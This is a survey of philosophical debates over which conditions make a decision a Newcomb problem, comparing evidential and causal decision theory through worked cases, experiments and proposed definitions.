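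Sobel then grants Eells's claim that repeated reflection would eventually make the man's act independent of whether there is popcorn, but argues that EDT would still give the wrong advice. At first, EDT favours going. When the man notices that he is inclined to go, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn, which strengthens the inclination. His act eventually gives him no further evidence, but only because he has already convinced himself that there is popcorn. Eells's defence works for the boxes and the lesion because one act dominates in those cases, so any theories that treat the states as independent of the acts must agree. Sobel's example seems to require that the man cannot tell an inclination produced by his own calculations from one produced by the screen. If he could, he would have no reason to treat the calculated one as a sign of popcorn.

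An act can remain evidence even after the agent knows her final decision. Sobel discusses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Jeffrey credited to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other as well. Sobel considers this possible but implausible, because the obstacles would have to be things like a cerebral haemorrhage, and prisoners have no reason to expect those to strike both of them together. In Huttegger's model of deliberation, EDT and CDT differ only for agents who expect not to be fully effective, which fits van Fraassen's prisoners. Khan doubts that the theories agree this widely. She shows that Huttegger's method does not reliably make them agree when an agent must choose between two cities and Death has probably foreseen her choice.

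### What a predictor knows about the agent

Eells applied the metatickle argument to Newcomb's problem as well as to smoking, and concluded that an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes. Whether that follows depends on what the predictor has noticed. Neal distinguishes the participant's own probability that the prediction is correct from an outside observer's, which rests on facts such as past frequencies. He argues that in a genuine Newcomb problem, the participant's probability must stay at R given everything she knows, including private facts, such as having hated her course on decision theory, and the progress of her thinking, such as a first inclination to take one box. An agent who meets this condition has no metatickle that would screen off her choice from the prediction.

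A rational agent could not meet it if the predictor has merely noted some category to which she belongs and she knows both the category and how the predictor uses it. She can then work out the prediction herself, and her choice adds no evidence. But if the predictor has detected how she will respond to an argument she has not yet considered, she can find that out only by considering the argument. Until she has done so, her choice is still evidence about the box. Eells's defence is therefore much more convincing for a felt urge than for a good predictor, who may know something about the agent's reasoning that she does not.

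Talbott's *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) distinguished standard Newcomb problems, in which the predictor genuinely predicts the agent's decision, from a non-standard problem in which she makes her forecasts come true by interfering so that the agent chooses as predicted. Talbott claimed that examples with common causes, especially those in which genes influence the choice, are equivalent to the non-standard problem, because the gene, like the interfering predictor, helps to produce the choice. He concluded that causal decision theory and its "epistemic" rival, when properly qualified, diverge only on standard problems, which would mean that the smoking lesion can't be used to test one theory against the other.

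Neal's conditions also exclude the interfering predictor, since the examination may not alter a participant's thinking except in mundane ways, such as boring her while she waits. But ruling out interference does not rule out a common cause in the standard problem. Huttegger thinks it reasonable to assume one, since something in the agent's mind must allow the predictor to forecast her choice. If so, predicting and interfering differ in how the cause works. A lesion that only creates an urge gives the agent one more reason to weigh, whereas a lesion that overrides her weighing of reasons is much closer to Talbott's interfering predictor. Talbott's claim of equivalence does not seem to hold for both kinds of lesion.

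Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, shares Talbott's suspicion of the realistic cases for a different reason. He argues that common causes and Prisoner's Dilemmas have diverted attention from what he takes to be the defining feature of the original problem, the peculiar apparent link between a choice and contents that someone has already fixed. That would limit the class to cases very like the original. It would exclude a lesion case in which the act remains evidence of the lesion given everything the agent knows, even though such a case produces the same conflict between EDT and CDT.

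### Why the choice must happen only once

Repetition can turn a dependence that is merely evidential into a causal one. Suppose that a machine fills the second box each morning according to what the agent did the day before. If she took one box yesterday, it puts in $1,000,000, and otherwise it puts in nothing. Today's contents are beyond her influence, but tomorrow's are not. By leaving the $1,000 today, she puts the million into tomorrow's box, and she will receive it whichever way she chooses then. If d is the probability that there will be a tomorrow, CDT recommends taking one box today whenever:

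d × $1,000,000 > $1,000

This holds if d is greater than 0.001, which is again the payoff ratio. EDT gives the same advice for the same reason. The agent remembers what she did yesterday, so she already knows what is in today's box, and today's act gives her no further evidence about it. The theories agree even though the predictor is perfectly reliable for anyone who never changes her mind.

Schmidt-Petri, in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2005), used repetition to explain why people are so divided about the original problem. Lewis had compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with taking one box as the cooperative act. Schmidt-Petri applied results from game theory to this comparison and argued that an agent should take both boxes if the game happens once, but only one if it repeats an indefinite number of times. The number has to be indefinite because, if both players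 know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, and the same reasoning then rules out cooperation in each earlier round. On his account, causal decision theorists are right about the single game and one-boxers are right about the repeated one. Either answer can look plausible because Nozick's description does not say clearly which game he meant.

Nozick's wording gives this diagnosis some support, since the being in his story has often predicted the agent's own choices before. Someone who imagines many such encounters may think a reputation for taking one box is worth having, and CDT can endorse that. But the diagnosis does not apply to someone who takes one box while fully accepting that she will never play again, because she is not relying on future rounds.

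Schmidt-Petri also argued that the predictor's success needs no supernatural explanation. The game is symmetrical, so two players who both maximise their payoffs will behave alike, whether they play once or repeatedly. This may explain a good record, but Levi's objection to overall accuracy applies here too, because such a record does not supply the conditional probabilities that EDT requires.

A definition should therefore require a *one-shot problem*, a choice that cannot affect later rounds or a reputation. In Neal's broad version of the requirement, participants must have no wish to influence predictions in future episodes or other participants' winnings, which he thinks probably means that nobody may take part twice. The agent may still see a record of other people's choices, which can help her estimate the predictor's reliability but gives her no influence over a later box.

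### Conditioning on everything the agent knows

These restrictions yield a test of total evidence. Let B be everything the agent knows when she decides, let A and A′ be two of her acts, and let S be a state that neither can affect. Her problem is Newcomb-like only if:

P(S | A and B) ≠ P(S | A′ and B)

Nozick's case of the man choosing between scholarship and baseball passes the test less clearly than the story suggests. The man already knows he would be happier as an academic. If his father's gene works by making scholarship attractive, that knowledge is his tickle, and he learns nothing more about who his father is by enrolling in graduate school. The case passes only if the gene also influences whether people act on the attraction, or if he does not know how strongly he feels it.

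B cannot include the choice itself. An agent who was certain of taking both boxes would give taking one box a probability of zero. The usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the act, so it would give no value conditional on taking one box. The test therefore has to apply while she still gives each act a nonzero probability.

Shared habits of reasoning can create a Newcomb-like problem where an urge does not. Schwarz's textbook describes a prisoner who is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight. Under EDT, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence, so EDT recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing. The prisoner may know everything about the upbringing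 and temperament she shares with her partner and still not know what people like them decide after thinking it through, in which case her own decision is new evidence about his.

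## Disputes over which conditions are necessary (1985–2023)

In 1985 Sobel objected to Lewis's claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. A prisoner who thinks that her partner reasons as she does learns something about him from her own decision, but another prisoner might be just as sure that the two of them will choose alike and learn nothing about him from hers. Sobel's objection raised the more general question of which features of Newcomb's story a decision must share to count as a Newcomb problem. Philosophers were still arguing about this in 2023.

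### Prisoners who choose alike for unrelated reasons

Sobel accepted that some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems, but argued that prisoners can be nearly certain they will choose alike without facing one. A nearly perfect predictor is almost sure to be correct given each act. A prisoner who is nearly certain of a match may not be nearly certain of it given each act, because she may have separate grounds for expecting her own choice and for expecting the other prisoner's.

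Suppose a prisoner is 99 per cent sure that she will take the thousand. From what she knows of her partner's character, she is also 99 per cent sure that he will take his, and she treats the two choices as independent. Her probability of a match is:

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

But the probability that he leaves his thousand is 0.01 whether she takes hers or leaves it. In Lewis's notation, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, so the probability difference a + b − 1 is zero. Under EDT as well as CDT, she should take the thousand. Levi found the same gap between overall accuracy and conditional reliability in descriptions of the predictor. Sobel noted that psychological twins are different. If each expects a match because they think the same way, a change in one twin's choice is evidence of a change in the other's. For Sobel, the important question is why each prisoner is convinced that the other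 thinks alike.

A 2023 defence of Lewis accepted Sobel's example but denied that it refutes the thesis. Lewis tied a predictor's reliability to how well the partner serves as a replica, and a replica must reason as the agent does. Sobel's prisoner expects her partner to make the same decision, not to reason the same way. Lewis's view therefore doesn't imply that her partner is a highly reliable predictor just because she is nearly certain their decisions will match.

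That reply is correct but incomplete, because Sobel's prisoner doesn't face even a Newcomb problem with an *unreliable* predictor. Her choice gives her no evidence about her partner's. If a Newcomb problem needs a probability difference above zero, she faces a Prisoner's Dilemma that isn't a Newcomb problem, so Lewis's thesis doesn't hold for every possible pair of prisoners. It does hold for prisoners who see some likeness between them, however faint, and Lewis was writing about such prisoners.

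### Can the prisoners be too much alike?

In 2013, Bermúdez argued for the stronger claim that whatever likeness would turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Newcomb problem also stops it from being a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Bermúdez argued that Lewis needs a link to get from the dilemma to the general version of Newcomb's problem: the partner leaves his thousand if and only if the potentially predictive process would justify predicting that the agent leaves hers. This link holds only if the partner is a reliable replica. Since the agent in Newcomb's problem knows the rules, each prisoner must also be highly confident that the link holds. But such a prisoner, Bermúdez argued, can't take seriously the two outcomes in which only one prisoner takes the thousand. She therefore can't believe that she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has four live outcomes.

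The 2023 defence rejected the first step on a point of logic. Lewis's condition is that the outcome of *some* potentially predictive process settles whether the agent gets the million, and the partner's own choice can be that process. Nothing has to link the partner's choice to a second process, just as someone who knows that Smith opened the safe needs no extra premise to conclude that somebody did. The prisoners need to know only the payoffs and that their situations are symmetrical.

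The second step also fails at the reliability Lewis had in mind. If a and b are both 0.51, the two supposedly impossible outcomes have a combined probability of 0.49, and EDT and CDT already recommend different choices when the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Even at 0.9, one pair in ten will choose differently from each other. Bermúdez's point is strong only near certainty, where it also applies to Newcomb's own table. A nearly infallible predictor makes two of that table's four cells nearly impossible, including the $1,001,000 cell, yet the argument for taking both boxes relies on those two cells.

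In later papers, and in his chapter for the 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Ahmed, Bermúdez shifted to contrasting parametric and strategic choices. In a *parametric* choice, only the agent's act varies and the environment fixes everything else. In a *strategic* choice, two or more players each have to consider what the others will rationally do. He classed the Prisoner's Dilemma as strategic and Newcomb's problem as parametric, arguing that the predictor effectively knows what the agent will do, does not really choose, and has no preferences among the outcomes. Lewis's defender answered that a reliable forecast is not knowledge, that the agent's act does not cause the prediction, and that a predictor presumably prefers being right. The last answer is weak, since Lewis allowed the predictor to be a machine without preferences.

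But the classification matters less than it seems to. Bermúdez holds that players in a game must treat one another's choices as independent. If independence is part of what "Prisoner's Dilemma" means, then by definition no Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Two prisoners who think alike would not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they faced the same prison sentences, but EDT and CDT could still give them opposite advice.

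Whether the theories conflict depends on those prison sentences. In one common version, both prisoners serve nine years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing always saves a prisoner one year, and her partner's silence saves her nine. The payoff ratio is therefore 1/9, and Lewis's threshold is about 0.556. Prisoners who think they have a 53 per cent chance of deciding alike, whichever way they choose, meet his structural conditions, but both theories recommend confessing.

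### Joyce, Bermúdez and Ahmed

Gallow (2019), reviewing the 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, found that its contributors used the term "Newcomb's problem" inconsistently and remarked that this would confuse newcomers.

Gallow retells the problem with an evil genius who has given the agent a sealed cheque. The agent wants to deprive her of as much money as possible, and can either pay her £1,000 or keep it. Years ago the genius scanned the agent's brain. She wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would pay and for £1,000 if she did not. Her predictions are right 60 per cent of the time, both for people who pay and for people who don't. EDT favours paying, with an expected gain of £599,400 against £400,600 for keeping the money, and CDT favours keeping it.

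Bermúdez's chapter, "Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?", sets five conditions on a problem of this kind. In terms of the boxes, they are:

1. Taking both boxes is better than taking one in each state.
2. Taking one box when the predictor foresaw it is better than taking both when the predictor foresaw that.
3. The states are causally independent of the acts.
4. The states depend probabilistically on the acts.
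5. EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two.

The list is partly redundant. Conditions 1 and 3 already guarantee that CDT recommends both boxes, and EDT could not recommend the dominated act unless the states depended probabilistically on the acts. The fifth condition adds that this dependence must be strong enough to outweigh the small prize. The case with $900,000 in the first box meets the first four conditions but not the fifth.

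Joyce also gives five conditions, but he starts from the mechanism behind the prediction. Each act is associated with a type of brain state, and the agent is certain that she will do the act if and only if she was in that state earlier. She also believes that the prediction correlates with the earlier state. Joyce's definition rules out backward causation, and according to Gallow, the five conditions together imply that EDT and CDT diverge.

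In his introduction to the collection, Ahmed describes the problem as a conflict between two principles. The first is that a rational agent should do what she thinks will cause her to achieve her aims. The second is that she should do what gives her the best evidence that she will achieve them.

| | Conditions | A case they exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Joyce | Five, including certainty that an earlier brain state matches the act, a correlation between that state and the prediction, and no backward causation | An agent who thinks her choice may be unpredictable |
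| Bermúdez | Dominance, the ranking in condition 2, causal independence, probabilistic dependence, and conflict between EDT and CDT | Any case without a dominant act |
| Ahmed | Conflict between the causal and the evidential principle | The boxes with $900,000 in the first |

The unpredictable agent comes from Reuben Stern's chapter. Stern suggests that someone who thinks she should not pay the genius should also suspect that the genius cannot predict her. The genius's good record would then come from people to whom the norms of rational choice apply less well. Gallow points out that an agent with this suspicion does not face Newcomb's problem on Joyce's definition, because she is no longer certain that her earlier brain state determines what she does.

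EDT and CDT may nevertheless disagree about what she should do. Let u be her probability that her choice is unpredictable, in which case it carries no information about the cheque. The probability difference is 0.2 for someone the genius can predict, so for this agent it is 0.2 × (1 − u). EDT recommends paying if:

0.2 × (1 − u) × £999,000 > £1,000

This holds for any u below about 0.995. Joyce's definition excludes her whenever u is above zero, even though the two theories would still conflict if she were 99 per cent sure that the genius cannot predict her. Gallow describes Joyce's characterisation as logically independent of Bermúdez's, but on Gallow's own account any case that meets Joyce's conditions also has the conflict that Bermúdez requires. This agent shows that the converse does not hold.

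Huw Price and Yang Liu's chapter departs more radically by defending an account on which facts about causation rest on facts about rational choice: roughly, C causes E if an agent who wanted only E would be rational to bring about C. If paying is an effective way to get the larger cheque, then paying *causes* the genius to have written it. CDT would then recommend paying, as EDT does. The decision that Price and Liu call Newcomb's problem is therefore not one by Joyce's or Bermúdez's definition. Spencer, in a review also titled *Newcomb's Problem*, presents their account as one side of a dilemma for causal decision theorists. The other side is an objective notion of causation, which preserves the usual verdict but, Price and Liu say, leaves it mysterious why causation should decide what is rational.

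Gallow traces these differences to the questions the contributors want to answer. Joyce wants to test theories of rational choice, so he needs a case in which they diverge. Price and Liu want to know whether the problem is an example of backward causation, and a definition that forbids backward causation would settle that in advance. This seems a fair defence of each definition separately, but it is also a reason to check the conditions before applying one chapter's conclusion about "Newcomb's problem" to another chapter.

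### The same decisions, counted differently

Philosophers also disagree about whether ordinary decisions, such as voting, qualify. Ahmed has suggested that some voters face a Newcomb problem, because their voting is evidence that like-minded people are voting too, although one vote almost never changes the result. Bermúdez doubts that staying at home is the dominant act, since loyalty and obligation may make voting worthwhile in itself. He also doubts that people treat their own votes as evidence of how others will vote. In a study that Ahmed cites, students who planned to vote Yes in a 1992 Canadian referendum expected a larger Yes vote than students who planned to vote No. Bermúdez replies that the Yes voters may have planned to vote that way because they hoped to be on the winning side.

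His main argument is more general and holds that an ideal agent can never face a Newcomb problem. The agent herself must be able to see the conflict, so she must know her payoffs, her probabilities and that she maximises expected utility. In the smoking case, knowing her payoffs includes knowing that she likes smoking, and this urge screens off her choice from the lesion.

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Ahmed's 2014 book defending EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz objects to the assumption about self-knowledge. He argues that an agent can reliably choose what is best given her beliefs and desires, as decision theory requires, without knowing what they are. He imagines a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it. Everyone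 with the gene smokes, so abstaining would show that she lacks it, and EDT recommends abstaining while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent.

Bermúdez could reply that such an agent cannot see the conflict and so, on his account, would have no Newcomb problem. But his argument has another weakness in the case of the boxes. Knowing that one likes smoking is informative because people differ in how much they like it. Nearly everyone prefers a million dollars to nothing, so an agent who looks at her own payoffs learns very little about what the predictor foresaw. She would have to know how she will reason from those payoffs, and she is still working that out.

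Ahmed himself was nearly as restrictive about real cases in 2014. According to Schwarz, he rejected most of the proposed examples, including the medical ones, and accepted only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bermúdez denies that even these are Newcomb problems, although he and Ahmed both require a conflict between EDT and CDT.

### Cases with no dominant act

Bermúdez's first condition requires a dominant act, and Lewis's offer of a thousand dollars to take or leave in effect required one too. But Sobel's popcorn buyer had no dominant act, and two better-known cases show what happens to the definitions when no act is dominant.

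Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought *Death in Damascus* into decision theory around 1980. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and will go there. The man's choice is evidence about where Death will be but cannot influence it. Neither city dominates, because each is the better place if Death is in the other.

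Suppose that survival is worth 100, the journey costs 1, and Death's conditional reliability is 0.9. EDT values staying at 10 and fleeing at 9, so it recommends staying. CDT needs the man's unconditional probability q that Death will be in Damascus:

U(stay) = 100 × (1 − q)

U(flee) = 100 × q − 1

If he is nearly sure that he will stay, q is close to 0.9, and CDT values fleeing at 89 and staying at 10. If he is nearly sure that he will flee, q is about 0.1, and the values are 9 for fleeing and 90 for staying. CDT therefore disagrees with EDT while he is inclined to stay and agrees with it while he is inclined to flee. Under a disagreement definition, whether he faces a Newcomb-like problem can change with his inclination, even though his beliefs about Death's accuracy stay the same.

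Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, devised a case without dominance in which the conflict does not come and go. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are 75 per cent accurate, and the buyer has no coin or other randomising device whose result she cannot foresee. The buyer's net gains are:

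| | Seller foresaw box 1 | Seller foresaw box 2 | Seller foresaw no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Given that the buyer takes a particular box, the probability that it contains money is 0.25. EDT values the purchase at:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Buying nothing has a value of zero, so EDT recommends that. CDT uses the buyer's unconditional probabilities. Call them p₁, p₂ and p₀ for the three columns. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. CDT values that box at no less than:

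0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

CDT therefore always recommends buying a box, although which box may depend on the buyer's current inclination. Neither purchase alone dominates buying nothing, but the average of the two is at least $0.50 in every column of the table, so they cannot both look worse than buying nothing.

The example still works if the seller is right only 55 per cent of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Under EDT, a purchase then has an expected loss of about five cents, while under CDT, buying the better box has an expected gain of at least five cents.

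The conflict also arises from the choice at the moment of purchase, not from the correlation alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage, in which the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. If the buyer knows on Monday that he will follow CDT on Tuesday, he expects to lose $0.25 on the sale, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying to cancel it. CDT treats a future choice as one more uncertain event in the world and takes its correlations into account. A test for Newcomb-like problems therefore has to specify which choice it is classifying and when that choice is made.

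Oesterheld and Conitzer call their cases "Newcomb-like", which would be a mistake if dominance were necessary. Their broader usage seems better, because the buyer's act is evidence about contents he cannot affect, and the theories' recommendations differ for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. Dominance makes CDT's recommendation independent of the agent's beliefs about the states, which is useful in a thought experiment, but act and state can be dependent without it. A definition that required dominance would exclude the sale. Unless it also required the theories' recommendations to conflict, it would include a version of the boxes in which both theories recommend the same act.

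### The price of each kind of definition

A disagreement definition is imprecise unless it specifies which versions of the theories must disagree. Cavalcanti's *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) defines a "Newcomb-type problem" as a decision problem in which CDT and BDT, its name for EDT, give different prescriptions. But both theories have several versions. The index of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* has separate entries for causal, counterfactual and "deliberational causal" decision theory. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take only one box. If CDT means Spohn's version, or Price and Liu's, it agrees with EDT about the original boxes, so the original problem is not a Newcomb-type problem under Cavalcanti's definition.

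Eells argued that an evidential decision theorist with enough self-knowledge will take both boxes. Gallow notes that Eells saw this as a defence of EDT in Newcomb problems, whereas Bermúdez uses closely related reasoning to conclude that there are no such problems for an ideal agent. They differ because they define the problem differently. If a Newcomb problem requires decision theories to disagree, then Eells's argument, if it succeeds, shows that agents with enough self-knowledge don't face one.

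Jeffrey later went further and argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions. As Joyce (2007) explains in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Jeffrey thought that people who face them cannot regard their deliberate choices as causes of outcomes, and so cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce replied that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. By making up her mind, she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. He concluded that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to EDT. Jeffrey and Joyce can disagree about the same problems if the definition of a Newcomb problem doesn't refer to any decision theory.

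An analyst can remove part of the difficulty by stipulating that EDT uses P(S | A), that CDT uses P(S), and that both probabilities are the agent's own at the moment of choice. The standard two-box problem then counts as Newcomb-like again, whatever Spohn or Eells would advise. Death in Damascus remains awkward because the agent's P(S) changes as he deliberates. On the version of CDT that Joyce defends in the 2018 collection, the agent should deliberate until his beliefs settle, which in the example above happens when q is 0.505. CDT then rates staying and fleeing equally and permits both, while EDT permits only staying. The analyst must still decide whether that counts as a disagreement.

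Structural definitions avoid all this, but they cover too many cases. A person who orders tea instead of coffee gives slight evidence about what her grandparents drank, which she can't change now, but nobody would call her order a Newcomb problem. Requiring the state to matter to the agent excludes this example, but not cases in which the state matters and the dependence is tiny. If a prisoner's average estimated reliability is 0.5001, the probability difference is 0.0002. Leaving the thousand then raises her expected winnings from the opaque box by $200 and costs her $1,000. She meets Lewis's structural conditions, even though the dependence is too small to change which option has the higher expected payoff.

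Cavalcanti connects the two approaches by arguing that wherever causal and conditional probabilities differ, a suitable choice of utilities will produce a Newcomb-type problem. For the prisoner with a difference of 0.0002, a prize of $100 would be enough, since EDT would favour giving it up for an expected gain of $200. A disagreement definition therefore covers only the cases whose actual payoffs produce a conflict, while a structural definition also covers those that could produce one with different payoffs.

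## Staged and buildable predictors checked against the conditions (1992–2026)

Bermúdez ended his 2018 chapter with a challenge to people who think Newcomb's problem counts against EDT. In a passage Neal quotes, he asked them for "a fully described decision problem" that meets the conditions, and for a convincing explanation of how a rational agent could have the conditional probabilities involved. Psychologists had already put people in front of supposed predictors when Ahmed, in 2014, dismissed even a predictor with 90 per cent accuracy as science fiction that no real person would ever face. Later writers have described predictors that somebody could perhaps build.

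### A program that did not exist

Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) mainly examined whether people play the Prisoner's Dilemma differently when they are unsure what the other player has done. After several dozen questions about such games, each of the 40 participants had a last chance to collect points, by taking either box B alone or both boxes. Box A held 20 points, and box B held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters said that a program developed at MIT had analysed the participant's answers during the session and predicted her preference in this problem. They added that, so far, 92 per cent of the people who took only box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both. Twenty-six participants (65 per cent) took box B alone, and 14 took both.

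Taken at face value, these figures put EDT and CDT in sharp conflict. The program's reliability was 0.92 for people who took one box and 0.83 for people who took both, so the probability difference was 0.75, far above the payoff ratio of 20/250, or 0.08. EDT recommends taking box B alone, which it values at 230 points against 62.5 for both boxes, while CDT recommends taking both.

The program was fictitious, however, and Neal denies that the participants faced a proper Newcomb problem. He considers the unequal accuracy a minor defect and the small stakes a more serious one. With only about a dollar at stake, participants may have cared about something other than the money and may not have bothered to question the program's record. They also had little time to think, since the whole session took about 40 minutes.

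It is also unclear whether the participants thought the record applied to them. Ahmed suggested that they believed the program detected the causes of their initial inclinations. A participant who noticed her own inclination would then learn nothing more by choosing, so EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal accepts this inference but sees little reason to think the participants held that belief, since the instructions mentioned only a pattern of preferences.

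The deception does not rule out a Newcomb problem, because Lewis measured reliability by the agent's degrees of belief, and an agent can believe a false record. A real program might also have worked. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. But with those prizes, the average reliability has to exceed only 0.54.

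Participants must also believe that their choice cannot affect the prediction, and experimenters have found this hard to ensure. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* questions whether participants believed this in the first controlled study, in which MacCrimmon and Larson (1979) found that 17 of 19 people would take one box. It also reports two new experiments about a game-show machine that has made two million predictions without error. The contestant may take or refuse $1,000, and the show has already paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if the machine predicted that she would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, while in the second, 61 of 92 took it.

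The experimenters made three changes for the second experiment. They stated in the description that the machine collects its information before the show, asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine is right, and recruited through a different website. The paper suggests that many people who refuse the thousand tacitly assume that refusing it causes them to get the million. Anyone who assumes this is not facing a Newcomb-like problem, given her own beliefs. Her situation is closer to Gilbert's game with the mindreader. The experiments cannot show how many people make this assumption, because the three changes were made at once, the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded about 71 per cent of recruits each time for failing checks or comprehension questions.

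### Neal's conditions

Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge in a preprint of August 2026, which gives the most explicit list of conditions so far, lettered (a) to (m). He requires the participants to be human and the predictor to be part of the physical world, unable to see the future. The predictor examines each participant without altering how she thinks, and fills the boxes before she enters a room where she can deliberate for as long as she needs. She believes the description of the set-up, cares only about the money she will receive, and values it in proportion to the amount.

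Neal also requires a population that includes careful thinkers and people who choose each way. This requirement bears on Bermúdez's argument that an ideal agent can never face a Newcomb problem. If all the participants were perfectly rational, they would choose alike and the predictor's task would be trivial. Neal's participant instead tries to reason well, but the people around her often make mistakes about decision theory, and she may make them too.

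The two conditions that matter most concern accuracy. Condition (i) uses the probabilities of an outside observer who has seen the predictor's record:

P(correct | one box) = P(correct | two boxes) = R

Condition (k) uses the participant's own probabilities, with B standing for everything she knows while deliberating:

P(correct | one box and B) = P(correct | two boxes and B) = R

Neal allows a small tolerance around R in both, since no real predictor would match it exactly.

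Condition (k) is stricter than the total-evidence test. The test requires only that the participant's probability of a full box differ between her acts, while (k) requires that probability to be R if she takes one box and 1 − R if she takes both. Neal acknowledges that condition (i) is partly a matter of convenience. Unequal accuracies can produce the same conflict, because EDT's recommendation depends only on their sum.

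### A predictor that knows only the participant's category

Neal's buildable predictor sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from how often people in that category take one box. For example, it might use 16 categories, based on whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The predictor can work even if these attributes do not influence the choice, as long as one-boxing is more common in some categories than in others.

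His simplest example has two categories. The larger contains 80 per cent of the population, and 5 per cent of its members take one box. The smaller contains the other 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of its members take one box. The obvious method is to predict that each person will do what most people in their category do. This correctly predicts the choices of 73.3 per cent of one-boxers and 89.4 per cent of two-boxers, so condition (i) fails.

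To equalise the two figures, the predictor has to randomise some of its predictions. It predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. The approximate results for 10,000 people are as follows.

| | Larger category | Smaller category | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Take one box | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| One-boxers predicted correctly | 55 | 1,100 | 1,155 (77.0%) |
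| Take both boxes | 7,600 | 900 | 8,500 |
| Two-boxers predicted correctly | 6,547 | 0 | 6,547 (77.0%) |

The best equal accuracy is therefore 0.770. A predictor that reaches it is right less often overall than the obvious method, which is right for 87 per cent of people. In another of Neal's examples, the predictor must forecast one box for 94 per cent of a category in which most people take both. Someone who wanted only a conflict between EDT and CDT would have no reason to forecast this way.

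The predictor also has to learn the one-boxing rates. Answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what people do with real money. Neal therefore imagines an unscrupulous experimenter who tells a trial group that the predictor is already accurate, perhaps bribing people to pose as past participants, and then records what the group does. If the rates do not support the accuracy she claimed, she claims a lower figure to a new group, and repeats this until the claim is true. Neal admits that this could fail. People who hear that the accuracy is 0.7 might be predictable with an accuracy of only 0.65, people who hear 0.65 with only 0.6, and so on down to chance. He thinks this unlikely, because he sees little reason for people to become less predictable when they have less faith in the predictor.

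### What the participant may know

Suppose a participant in the two-category example knows all these rates but does not know her own category. This is plausible if the categories depend on something like a gene variant. Before choosing, she gives herself a 20 per cent chance of belonging to the smaller category. Taking one box would raise that chance to about 73 per cent, and taking both would lower it to about 11 per cent. Her probability that the second box is full would be 0.77 if she takes one box and 0.23 if she takes both, as condition (k) requires.

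If she learns that she belongs to the larger category, the dependence vanishes. The predictor fills the box for 13.9 per cent of people in that category, chosen at random, whatever they go on to do:

V(one box) = 0.139 × $1,000,000 = $139,000

V(two boxes) = 0.139 × $1,001,000 + 0.861 × $1,000 = $140,000

EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. An outside observer would still find that the predictor correctly predicts 77 per cent of one-boxers and 77 per cent of two-boxers, so condition (i) holds and (k) fails. Given her category and its prediction rate, her choice provides no further evidence about the contents of the box.

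The category alone would not usually be enough. If she does not know how people in her category tend to choose, her own choice is evidence about them, and therefore about how often the predictor fills their boxes. Neal calculates this for participants who start with various expectations about one-boxing rates and then learn that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7. If the two categories are the same size and the participant expects the same one-boxing rates in each, her probability that the prediction is correct stays at 0.7 whichever way she chooses. If their shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and she initially considers every one-boxing rate equally likely, that probability becomes about 0.72 in the larger category and 0.63 in the smaller.

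Some of his participants are much further from R. One belongs to the smaller category and initially expects two-boxing to be more common, especially in the larger category. Her probability of a correct prediction is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both. Neal gives this as a case in which (k) fails. But EDT still values one box at $769,000 and both at $714,000, so it still conflicts with CDT. This means (k) is too strict a condition for that conflict. The result helps Neal against Bermúdez, because a predictor could fall well short of (k) and still produce the disagreement Bermúdez asked for.

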